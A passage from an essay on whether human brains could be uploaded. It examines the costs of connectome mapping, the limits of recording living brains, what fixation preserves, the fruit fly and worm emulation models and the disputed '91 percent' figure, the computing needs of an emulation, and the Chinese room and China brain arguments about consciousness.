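That is roughly 150 million years of full-time work. The sample was a slab less than a fifth of a millimeter thick, and a complete neuron with all its branches would take longer to check. But about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and many of those are small and simple. Ten thousand people working for ten years could spend only about eight seconds on each neuron, so software would have to do nearly all the checking.

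### Too expensive, or impossible

With *PATHFINDER*, a system from Januszewski's group at Google, a person could proofread high-quality images 84 times as fast as before. If that held for a whole human brain, the proofreading would fall from 300 billion hours to about 3.6 billion, which is still 1.8 million years of full-time work. Januszewski and Jain report that adding artificial neurons to the training data has since made the system faster and more accurate, although a fly map still takes years of human effort.

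The cost of mapping a neuron, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, adjusted for inflation. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. The actual costs may be higher because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a young fish. Proofreading just the nearby branches of one difficult mouse neuron costs about $400, though newer images may reduce that to $80.

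Zanichelli and colleagues expect a serious attempt to map a mouse brain to cost between $100 million and the low billions. At $1 billion, a mouse map would cost about $14 per neuron. For a human map to cost the same total, the price per neuron would have to fall to just over one cent, 8,600 times less than for the zebrafish. The price fell 165-fold between the worm and the zebrafish, over about four decades. Philip Shiu, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, owns shares in Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation, which is a reason for some caution about their hopeful forecasts, though the past prices don't depend on those forecasts.

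These figures show that a human scan is far too expensive now, but not that it always will be. To show that, a critic would need to identify a part of the work that must stay expensive. Proofreading is a poor candidate because software has been getting better at it. Imaging is a better candidate because people have to build and run the microscopes, but the microscopes can work on different pieces at the same time, and there is no known reason the cost per voxel must stay at its present level.

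The need to slice the brain may be the critics' best argument that it can't be recorded in enough detail. A human brain is about 93 millimeters high, so cutting it into layers 30 nanometers thick would produce about three million layers, each far too wide for present equipment. Technicians would first have to divide the brain into slabs and blocks without losing much tissue at the cuts. Lost or damaged sections are a leading cause of tracing errors, and cutting smooth slabs gets harder as brains get bigger. Better AI doesn't stop a knife from tearing tissue, but barcodes could help software rejoin axons across a gap, and X-rays might allow much thicker slabs. The difficulty is serious, but it doesn't show that slicing can never be improved enough.

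A lack of funding would not make uploading impossible, though it may prevent it from ever happening. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health committed $150 million over five years to 11 projects on mapping brain connections, and changes in its priorities have since affected at least one of the largest.

### Recording a living brain

The wiring alone doesn't show how each neuron behaves, so researchers record living neurons. It is better to stimulate one neuron while recording another, because many different combinations of cell properties can produce the same ordinary activity.

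No one has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts are in larval zebrafish, which are transparent. A microscope can follow more than 70,000 of their neurons using a protein that glows when a cell is active, but it takes only about one image per second, far too slow to detect single spikes. In mice, researchers have followed up to a million neurons near the surface of the brain at two images per second. In people, a probe inserted during surgery has recorded about 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

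Zanichelli and colleagues compare recordings by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of measurements per second, up to a limit of 200. For a whole human brain at that limit:

86 × 10⁹ neurons × 200 per second ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ measurements per second

The million-neuron mouse recording made two million measurements per second, nearly nine million times fewer than recording a whole human brain would require. Brain tissue scatters light, so better cameras won't close that gap. Microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimeters, and the glowing proteins that reveal neural activity require genetic changes to the neurons. Electrodes reach deeper, but each one must push through living tissue to record the cells near it.

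A preserved brain avoids the problems of recording a living one. It doesn't move or need blood, researchers can take it apart to reach the middle, and a slow scan doesn't miss any activity because there is none. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider mapping a mammal's brain very difficult but not fundamentally limited, while they call complete recording of a living human brain "permanently out of reach".

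"Permanently" may be too strong, since they allow that "neural dust", speculative tiny sensors scattered through the brain, might overcome the problem in mice. But they give good reasons to doubt any plan that needs a full recording from a living person. Scanning that leaves the original unharmed faces the same obstacles. So does gradual replacement, though its devices could learn to imitate a few cells at a time.

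With destructive scanning, researchers would instead predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. They would learn the rules in small animals, where they can measure both activity and structure, and then apply them to maps of human brains. Januszewski and Jain's team has released a preliminary dataset, *Fish Fire&Wire*, that combines whole-brain activity and wiring from the same zebrafish. If such rules prove too unreliable, a map of a dead brain may not be enough to build a working model. A critic could combine that failure with the limits on live recording to argue that a human brain can't be recorded in enough detail. That argument is much better than one based on cost, but it depends on how well models built from these maps perform.

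### What preservation keeps

Preserving a brain with chemical fixatives stops all activity, so anything stored only in the pattern of firing is lost. Long-term memory doesn't appear to be stored that way. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and after rewarming the patient still remembers life before the operation.

Good fixation keeps much of the brain's structure. Microscope images show synapses and even the small packets of neurotransmitter inside them, and antibodies can still label particular proteins in expanded tissue. Other relevant details may not survive. Zanichelli and colleagues list the shapes of individual molecules among the details that an emulation might need. Expansion methods generally break down or unfold proteins so that the tissue can swell, which would probably erase that information. If the strength of a memory depended on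 how certain proteins were folded, a scan could record every protein in the right place and still lose the memory. An engineer would then need a way to read the folding before expansion, or some visible trace of it, such as the size of the synapse.

The best images also come from tissue preserved under unusually good conditions. Laboratory animals receive the fixative as they die, and the human sample came from a living patient having surgery for epilepsy. When someone dies in a hospital, the brain may go without blood flow for hours before preservation can begin. By then cells have started to break down, and blocked vessels may keep the chemicals out. Today's maps are therefore much weaker evidence about what remains after an ordinary death than about what prompt preservation can save. A person could improve the odds by arranging for preservation to begin immediately, where the law allows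 it.

The decisive test would be to teach an animal something, preserve its brain, and have researchers who don't know what it learned work it out from the scan. As a step toward this, researchers recently mapped a circuit in the elephantnose fish's hindbrain that learns to predict sensory signals. Januszewski and Jain say the map helped produce the most complete model so far of how a vertebrate brain learns. But researchers still can't read what an individual fish has learned. Until they can, the claim that preservation keeps a person's memories rests on the survival of the structures that probably hold them.

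### The measurement-defined emulation scale

People often judge progress toward emulation by the number of neurons in a model. A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang argues that this is the wrong measure, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*. Zhang and colleagues are interested in a "digital twin", a model of one person's brain that stays up to date as new measurements arrive. Their "measurement-defined emulation scale" relates how faithful such a model can be to three properties of the available measurements:

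- **Resolution:** how fine the measurements are.
- **Completeness:** how much of the brain they cover.
- **Updatability:** whether researchers can repeat them as the brain changes.

By this standard, a model with 86 billion neurons could be a poor copy of any particular person if its builders had guessed most of the connections. The scan of a cubic millimeter of human cortex has excellent resolution, but it covers almost none of the brain, and nobody can measure that tissue again in the person's brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole living brain and doctors can repeat it, but each measurement averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

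Zhang's group proposes combining the methods. Electron microscopes would provide fine detail from small regions, broader surveys would provide the usual mix of cell types and circuits, and whole-brain scans would be used to fit the resulting model to an individual. The model could be useful for testing a treatment, but it would be a poor way to upload someone because most of its synapses would be typical ones. As with reconstructive uploading, one person's memories can't be recovered from what human brains have in common.

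The group considers a full map of a human brain's synapses far beyond what is technically and economically feasible today. But an upload from a preserved brain doesn't need everything a digital twin needs, because there are no later changes to record once the original has died. The scan has to be sufficiently fine and complete only once, although the model still needs rules for how its own synapses should change. The difficulty of repeatedly measuring a living brain is therefore a problem for digital twins and for any form of uploading that spares the original, but it doesn't show that a preserved brain can't be measured.

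## Can a recorded brain be made to run

A connectome, the map of a brain's wiring, can't be run as a simulation until someone adds equations for how the neurons behave. The strongest empirical argument against brain emulation is that the wiring doesn't determine those equations. Two brains with the same wiring could respond differently to the same smell if their cells differed in ways the map left out. To show that emulation is impossible, a critic would also have to show that nobody can recover the missing facts from a better scan or learn them from other brains, or that no computer could run the finished model.

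### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The roundworm C. elegans has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome since 1986, but nobody has emulated its nervous system. Critics of uploading often argue that if forty years haven't been enough to emulate 302 neurons, emulating the human brain's 86 billion looks hopeless.

Francesco Randi and colleagues tested the worm's wiring directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They used light to activate one neuron at a time in living worms and recorded which other neurons responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals did not spread as expected from the anatomy, and some neurons responded although no synapse linked them to the activated cell. Using mutant worms, the researchers traced part of the difference to neuropeptides, signaling molecules that drift from cell to cell without using synapses,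 along routes that a wiring map doesn't show.

The result counts against the idea that a brain could be run from its wiring alone. But Randi and colleagues often found these responses where one cell made a neuropeptide and the other had a receptor for it, and a scan could in principle label both molecules.

The most advanced worm model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It combines the connectome with detailed models of individual cells and a simulated body, and it crawls toward a target, zigzagging as a real worm does. It cannot learn because its synapses never change, and it is not a copy of any particular worm.

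Schons, who worked on the 2025 report with Zanichelli, blames the slow progress on a lack of recordings in *Building Brains on a Computer*. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm that is held still and less than a third in one that is free to crawl. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second and twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Schons adds that the smallest animals can be harder to record than larger ones. This is a fair answer to the complaint about forty years, since for most of that time nobody could measure what most of the neurons were doing, but it is also a concession that the connectome was not enough.

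### What wiring predicts in a fly

Wiring turned out to predict much more in the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the adult fly's connectome into a running model with very little added. They gave every neuron the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" equations:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

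Here vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, and gᵢ is the input reaching it from other neurons. The input decays over about 5 milliseconds (τ) and the voltage over about 20 (T). When neuron j fires, gᵢ changes by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse from j to i, rising if j releases an excitatory neurotransmitter and falling if it releases an inhibitory one. If the voltage climbs from its resting value of −52 millivolts to −45, neuron i fires and resets.

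Because the input fades four times faster than the voltage, a jump in gᵢ raises the voltage by only about 16 percent of its size at the peak. A resting neuron therefore needs

7 ÷ (0.16 × 0.275) ≈ 160

excitatory synapses acting together before it fires. The 0.275 millivolts was the only number that Shiu and colleagues were free to tune. They took the others from earlier measurements and models.

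They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, the proboscis. With the real wiring, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in one run out of 100. The response therefore depended on this particular pattern of connections.

The model also made a prediction that surprised the researchers. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to weak salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. When Shiu and colleagues used light to activate the same neurons in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis toward a weak sugar solution but still extended it toward a strong one.

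The tests most relevant to emulation are those in which the researchers silenced neurons. The model predicted that six cell types would be necessary for a fly to respond to water, and silencing them in real flies confirmed five. It also predicted that five others would be unnecessary, and was right about four. Silencing helps test whether a model reproduces the internal causes of a fly's behavior, as an emulation must, because a model that merely matched the fly's outputs would have no reason to fail in the same way when it lost the same part.

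A second model covers part of the fly's visual system. According to HHMI Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome*, it predicts the activity of 64 types of neuron and reproduces the results of more than two dozen earlier experiments. HHMI Janelia describes this as prediction from the connectome alone, which is a slight overstatement. The modelers also trained the network on a visual task, and Shiu and colleagues count 734 adjustable numbers in it. The wiring and the task together determined much that the wiring alone left open.

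Neuroscientists disagree about how far such results will extend. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Sebastian Seung of Princeton, a leader of the fly mapping project, calls these results the beginning of a new field of "connectome-based brain simulation".

### What the "91 percent" measures

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91 percent agreed. That figure has since become the best-known number in brain emulation, though people usually cite it to mean something else.

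Most of the 164 predictions came from one experiment. The researchers activated each of 106 cell types in living flies and noted whether the fly lifted its proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would produce the movement, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But only 14 types produced the movement, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87 percent. On the other 58 predictions, the model was right 84 percent of the time.

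The model found 10 of the 14 cell types that mattered, with only one false positive, which is impressive for a model with one tuned parameter. But the result covers only two small circuits, one for feeding and one for cleaning the antennae, and the model had no body.

In March 2026 the head of the brain emulation company Eon Systems made a much larger claim. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) credited the company's virtual fly with "91% behavior accuracy" but didn't explain how this was measured. The same figure appears in the earlier paper, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon, and no other source is apparent. Nobody has published a measurement of how often the virtual fly acts like a real one, and if the figure came from the earlier paper, it doesn't mean that the virtual fly does so 91 percent of the time.

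The 91 percent figure has kept spreading. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) repeats it as a measure of how well the virtual fly behaves. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* includes the statement that the earlier model predicted "motor behavior at 95% accuracy", a figure that matches the score on the 106 cell types.

### A fly in a virtual body

Eon Systems' video shows a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean itself, walks on and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it works. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, software reads a few of its output neurons, and the body moves for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

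| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections and their strengths | The connectome, with strength estimated by counting synapses |
| Which neurons excite and which inhibit | Software predictions from microscope images |
| Behavior of each neuron | The same simple equations for all |
| Vision | A separate published model, with little influence on what the fly does |
| Link between brain and body | A few output neurons, with their effects chosen by hand |
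| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Nerve cord | Missing |

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. In Eon Systems' version, two kinds steer, another sets the walking speed, and a few others start grooming or feeding. Eon compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, and warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. The warning appeared two days after Andregg's announcement, and far fewer people are likely to have read it.

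*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the simulated body produces most of the behavior that impresses viewers. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into coordinated steps, whereas the virtual fly has controllers that already produce the steps. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward would produce much the same video. The post still favors uploading a fly and predicts that doing so will take years of patient measurement.

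Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. In that case, as the post points out, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and so is any brain model that uses some real anatomy. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu said that the fly is not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

The "digital sphinx" in that headline is an experiment that illustrates the critics' point. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a simulated fly body. They fed readings from the body's 148 sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of six legs, rewarding it for matching the joint movements of real flies. The simulated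 fly walks very realistically, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's connectome, because all the learning happened in the trained network.

The Transmitter reports that Eon used the same kind of training, while Eon Systems describes hand-set links and controllers that learned by imitation. The criticism applies to both accounts, since in each the skill of walking comes from outside the connectome. Lifelike movement is therefore not evidence of a faithful brain model when another part of the system could have produced it.

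The sphinx doesn't undermine the 2024 results. Shiu and colleagues used no trained translator, and they ran the control that Eon's video lacks. When they shuffled the wiring, the response disappeared. A virtual fly could pass the same kind of test if it stopped behaving like a fly when its makers shuffled its brain's wiring. Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon's announcement by asking the field to agree on success criteria and ways to measure them.

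The need for such tests grew in September 2026, when the male fly's connectome inspired a wave of hobby projects. Pinheiro (2026), in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft*, describes one that stores more than 176,000 neurons and their wiring in a 23-megabyte file and runs them inside a video game. In another, a simulated fly appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that the project's author said the fly was overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault could find source code for only some of these projects, and most of those did not connect sensation to movement in a full loop.

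### Why bigger models are not better copies

A team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, as many as a human brain has. Schons reports that the model needed 14,000 graphics chips and ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours.

The team had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show individual neurons. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, several times fewer than real neurons have. This is the kind of model Zhang's group warned about, with the right number of neurons but mostly guessed connections. It showed that a computer can handle a network of this size, but as a copy of a brain it is much worse than the fly model, which has about 670,000 times fewer neurons.

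Mouse models fall between the two. The Allen Institute describes a model of the visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent of the number in a mouse's brain. In 2025 a Japanese and American team ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Modelers working at this scale have to generate most connections from statistics about which cell types usually connect.

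### What the models leave out

An emulation also needs data on which neurons fire without being excited. The fly model assumed that none do, which caused some of its mistakes. For example, activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but the model did not predict this. Phantom is inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suspect that it works by quieting another inhibitory neuron that normally holds back the feeding circuit. In the model, that second neuron was already silent, so inhibiting it changed nothing.

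The model's prediction for a cell type called Usnea failed for a different reason. These cells are important for feeding in real flies but not in the model. The researchers guessed that the cells might use neuropeptides. They disabled a gene that neurons need to process these molecules, in the Usnea cells only, and the flies fed as poorly as if the cells had been silenced.

Neuropeptides are one kind of neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how whole groups of neurons respond. Neuromodulators help make a hungry fly react to sugar differently from a full one. They also mean that a single wiring diagram can support several patterns of activity, as biologists have found in the small cluster of neurons that controls a crab's stomach. The fly model has no hunger or arousal, so it always responds to sugar the same way.

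It also treats every synapse as equally strong, so ten synapses have ten times the effect of one. Real synapses differ in size and in their receptors. It leaves out gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons, and glia, the non-neuronal cells that clear away neurotransmitters and help regulate synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues write that nobody knows how much most of these features matter, which makes it hard to decide what data to collect first.

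### A brain that cannot learn

The most serious omission is plasticity. In one common description of it, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. If Δt is the time from the first neuron's spike to the second's, the change in strength is

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt is positive

Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) when Δt is negative

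where the constants A₊, A₋, τ₊ and τ₋ differ between types of synapse. In the fly model, Δw is always zero.

A real fly that gets an electric shock whenever it smells a certain odor soon learns to avoid that odor. In the model, the shock and the odor set off a burst of activity, and then the voltages leak away. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, less than one ten-thousandth of any disturbance remains after a fifth of a second. Unless some loop of neurons keeps itself firing, the model returns to its starting state and responds to the odor the next time just as it did before the shock. Andregg acknowledges that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories.

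It is easy to add rules for plasticity, or how synapses change, to a model, but the right rules are hard to find. Some changes last less than a second, others take hours, and the growth and loss of synapses go on for weeks. The slower changes depend on chemistry inside the cell, including which genes are active. The microscopes that can resolve every synapse in a piece of brain work only on dead tissue, so they can't show the same synapses before and after learning. Researchers can grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine them at set times, but a dish may not reproduce what happens in a living brain.

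Errors in these rules would also be hard to notice. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can impair a person's ability to form new memories while leaving them able to hold a conversation. An upload whose rules were slightly wrong might likewise talk normally on its first day, recognize its family and pass every test its makers could think of, then months later become forgetful, anxious or fixated on something trivial. Only a long trial would reveal the problem, and if the upload were conscious, the trial would be an experiment on a person.

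This objection is stronger than one about the number of neurons, because a larger computer wouldn't solve the problem. But it concerns something scientists don't know, and there is no sign that they can't learn it. The rules are probably much the same from person to person, although the wiring differs. If so, researchers would have to discover most of the rules only once and could reuse them for every later upload, adjusting for genetic differences.

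### Can function be read from molecules

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that optimism about emulation may be misplaced, and that emulation is no more promising than the other speculative routes to superintelligence. He traces the optimism to computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computing, which makes emulation look possible in principle, and to research on connectomes, which makes it look feasible in practice.

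If computationalism is true, some program does what the worm's brain does. The connectome narrows down which program it is but leaves a great many candidates, so someone could accept computationalism, have a perfect map of the worm's brain, and still not know which program to run.

The usual reply is that a scan can label molecules as well as trace wiring, and that software might infer from those molecules how each synapse works. The fly model already does this in a small way. No one measured whether each of its neurons excites or inhibits the others, so Shiu and colleagues relied on the neurotransmitters that software had inferred from the images. Usnea is also encouraging, since a label for neuropeptides would have shown the modelers that the cell needed different treatment.

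The remaining rules would have to come from small animals, and Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that inferring function from structure is still unsolved even in these animals. Very few datasets include both structure and activity from the same individual.

Rules learned from a fish might also fail in a person. Researchers could check them against neurons in tissue that surgeons have removed from people, but nobody knows how to make a complete recording of a human brain, so they could not compare a complete model with a recording of the same brain. They would have to trust rules that had worked in flies, then mice, then perhaps monkeys. Mandelbaum's pessimism is most convincing on this point.

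One commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggested that large brains may tolerate modeling errors better than small ones. In a worm, almost every neuron does a different job, so one mismodeled cell can ruin a behavior. In a brain with billions of neurons, many cells do similar work, and their average may come out right even if each model is a little wrong. Another commenter objected that this helps only if the errors are independent. If a modeler overlooked a whole signaling pathway, the model of every cell that used it would be wrong in the same direction. Both points seem right, which suggests that a human emulation could tolerate inaccurate models of individual neurons but not the omission of a type of signal.

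### Grading the fly model

Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on seven properties, each with levels that run from pure simulation to emulation. They define a "minimal brain emulation" by the properties a model must have to count as an emulation. A model that met this standard would be the right kind to test for accuracy, but it could still be inaccurate.

| Property | Emulation end of the scale | Shiu's fly model |
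|---|---|---|
| Connections | Complete and verified connectome | Close: a real connectome, but without gap junctions |
| Share of neurons | Roughly the whole body | Whole brain, no nerve cord |
| Cell types | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Two: excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | Full, including growth and loss of synapses | None |
| Detail within each neuron | Several compartments | A single point |
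| Neuromodulation | Interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Timing | Microseconds or faster | Fine enough for individual spikes |

The model includes 127,400 of the 139,255 neurons in the finished female map, or 91 percent, just above the 90 percent that Zanichelli and colleagues require for a "whole brain". (This figure is unrelated to the other 91 percent.) It is at the pure simulation end of the scale on plasticity and neuromodulation. Eon's version adds a body, but its brain would get the same grades.

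Schons offers a shorter list of essentials: the wiring, some non-neuronal cells and modulators such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model of any animal has all of them, so nobody has yet emulated a brain. The virtual fly neither proves that uploading works nor counts as a failed emulation, because it left out parts that everyone in the field expects an emulation to need.

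### How large a computer

If scientists did learn the rules, someone would still have to run the model. In one scenario that Zanichelli and colleagues consider, each neuron has five compartments and the computer updates everything 10,000 times a second. Each synapse takes about 8 operations per update, or 80,000 a second, and each neuron about 3.45 million a second. For a human brain:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 8 × 10⁴ = 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

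8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 3.45 × 10⁶ = 0.03 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of the necessary kind each second. (Its advertised speeds are higher, but they apply to the large matrix multiplications of AI models, which brain models don't use much.) Then:

1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 6.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 200,000 chips

If the average neuron fires about once a second, much of that work is unnecessary, because nothing has happened at a synapse for nearly all of its 10,000 updates per second. A program can instead leave a synapse alone until a spike arrives and then calculate everything that has changed since the last one, which takes about 100 operations. The synapses would then need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and the whole model could run on about 5,000 chips if we ignore the work of sending spikes between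 them.

The chips also have to remember the state of every synapse, however seldom it changes. With plasticity included, that takes roughly 3 to 5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

3 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 8 × 10¹⁰ = 37,500 chips

5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 8 × 10¹⁰ = 62,500 chips

Memory therefore determines the size of the machine. Estimates as low as 10,000 chips of this type assume that the state can shrink to 0.8 petabytes, for instance by storing numbers less precisely and deleting the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work properly afterward. A safer way to reduce the number of chips is to use newer ones with more memory. Zanichelli and colleagues mention one with 288 gigabytes, and between 10,400 and 17,400 of those would hold the full 3 to 5 petabytes.

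A machine of that size is expensive, but companies already build data centers on this scale for AI, so a lack of computing power wouldn't make emulation impossible if this level of detail is enough. If an emulation had to follow the molecules inside each synapse, it would need far more computing power than these figures suggest, and the objection would be much stronger.

Speed is a separate problem. A slow emulation would still be an emulation, even if a person running at 1/120 of normal speed experienced only a month in ten years. But Hanson's economy needs ems that run a thousand times faster than a human brain. At that rate, a computer that updates 10,000 times per second of brain time has a tenth of a microsecond for each update. Light travels only 30 meters in that time, so a signal couldn't cross a large data center before the next update was due. Engineers could reduce some of this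 delay by packing the hardware more tightly, or tolerate some of it by exchanging spikes less often, since signals in a real brain also take time to travel along an axon. With today's chips, though, an emulation probably couldn't keep up with a living brain.

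## Would running the right program be enough for consciousness

Suppose engineers solve every problem of scanning and modeling and run a perfect emulation of a woman's brain. A critic could still deny that the emulation feels anything. Observing it wouldn't settle the question, because nobody has an instrument that detects experience, and the emulation would say it was conscious whether or not it was. The critic therefore needs an argument, and most of the well-known ones are against the claim that running the right program is enough for a mind, whatever machine runs it.

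### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. People outside send in stories and questions, and an English rulebook tells him which characters to send back. He identifies the characters only by their shapes. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he has no idea what the characters mean. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

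Searle later gave the argument a formal version, which SIUE's *Searle* sets out roughly like this:

1. Programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they handle symbols by their form.
2. Minds have semantics, meaning that their thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

The usual answer is that Searle is only part of a larger system. Searle, the rulebook and the notes together might understand Chinese, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle replies that he could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

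The man doesn't understand Chinese, but it doesn't follow that nothing inside him does. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console. The laptop's own operating system can't read the console's games, but the imitation console can, even though it is only activity in the laptop. In the same way, the man's calculations might produce a second mind that understands Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, and says his opponents have no reason to believe in the second mind except that the answers are good. That is a fair complaint, since the systems reply doesn't show that anything understands Chinese. But Searle set out to show that nothing does, and he can't establish that just by showing that the man doesn't.

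The example also draws some of its force from the picture of a man with a phrasebook. In one scenario from Zanichelli and colleagues, emulating a human brain takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations for each second of brain activity. At one operation per second, the man would need

1.4 × 10¹⁹ seconds ≈ 440 billion years

to work through one second of a Chinese speaker's thoughts, which is about 30 times the age of the universe. Speed may not matter in principle, but nobody has a reliable sense of what a process like that would or wouldn't produce.

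### A brain made of water pipes

Searle also considered a case very close to an upload, in which the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. He imagines the man running this program with a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and after all the right "firings" the answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the arrangement copies only the formal pattern of the firings. It leaves out the brain's "causal properties, its ability to produce intentional states", meaning states that are about something.

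Water pipes do have causal properties, though. If the flow through each connection depends on the others the way synapses depend on one another, the pipes share the brain's pattern of cause and effect but not its chemistry. Searle thinks the chemistry may well matter, and compares the mind to lactation and photosynthesis. He may be right, but the only evidence his example offers is that thinking pipes seem odd.

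Searle's conclusion is also weaker than a critic of uploading needs. He agrees that machines can think, because people are machines, and he allows that Martians made of different materials might think too. He also grants that a digital computer can think, in the sense that a brain can be described as one. He denies only that anything thinks *solely* because it runs a certain program. A computer running an upload could therefore be conscious if its hardware contributed whatever the program lacks. To rule out conscious uploads, the critic has to show that no hardware able to run an upload could do this.

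### The China brain

The philosopher Ned Block offered a similar case in 1978. The people of China organize themselves to do the work of a brain, passing signals by radio and controlling an artificial body. (With 1.4 billion people and 86 billion neurons, each person would have to play about 60 neurons.) Block's argument is directed at functionalism:

1. If the right functional organization is enough for consciousness, the nation as a whole would have experiences of its own, in addition to those of its citizens.
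2. It would not.
3. So the right functional organization is not enough.

The claim that the nation would feel nothing rests on intuition. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) answers that it seems just as odd for a mass of 10¹¹ neurons to have experiences, "and yet it happens". In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma add that many such bizarre systems would lack a brain's organization, for instance because their parts interact too infrequently. They argue that if a system did have that organization, its strangeness would not be evidence that it wasn't conscious.

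Intuition deserves some weight when there is little other evidence. But people's intuitions about what has a mind come from dealing with people and animals, whose faces and movements they can see. Someone who knew only what brain tissue looks like would probably not guess that it could feel anything.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched, so why, Searle asked, would a simulation of understanding understand anything? The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci prefers photosynthesis. In a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky that *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013) quotes, he points out that scientists can simulate its chemical reactions in a computer but will never get sugar out. He used the comparison again in a reply to Chalmers, *Mind uploading: a philosophical counter-analysis* (2014). The reasoning is roughly this:

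1. Simulating a physical process does not produce what the process produces.
2. Consciousness is something that a physical process in the brain produces.
3. So simulating a brain does not produce consciousness.

But some simulations do produce the thing they simulate. For example, a program that simulates a pocket calculator down to its logic gates can actually add 2 and 2.

| Simulated thing | Is the result a real one? | What makes it real |
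|---|---|---|
| Rainstorm | No | Water and wind |
| Digestion | No | Chemical breakdown of food |
| Photosynthesis | No | Sugar made from water and carbon dioxide |
| Calculation | Yes | The right steps from question to answer |
| Computer | Yes | The ability to run programs |
| Money | Yes | A record that people accept as payment |

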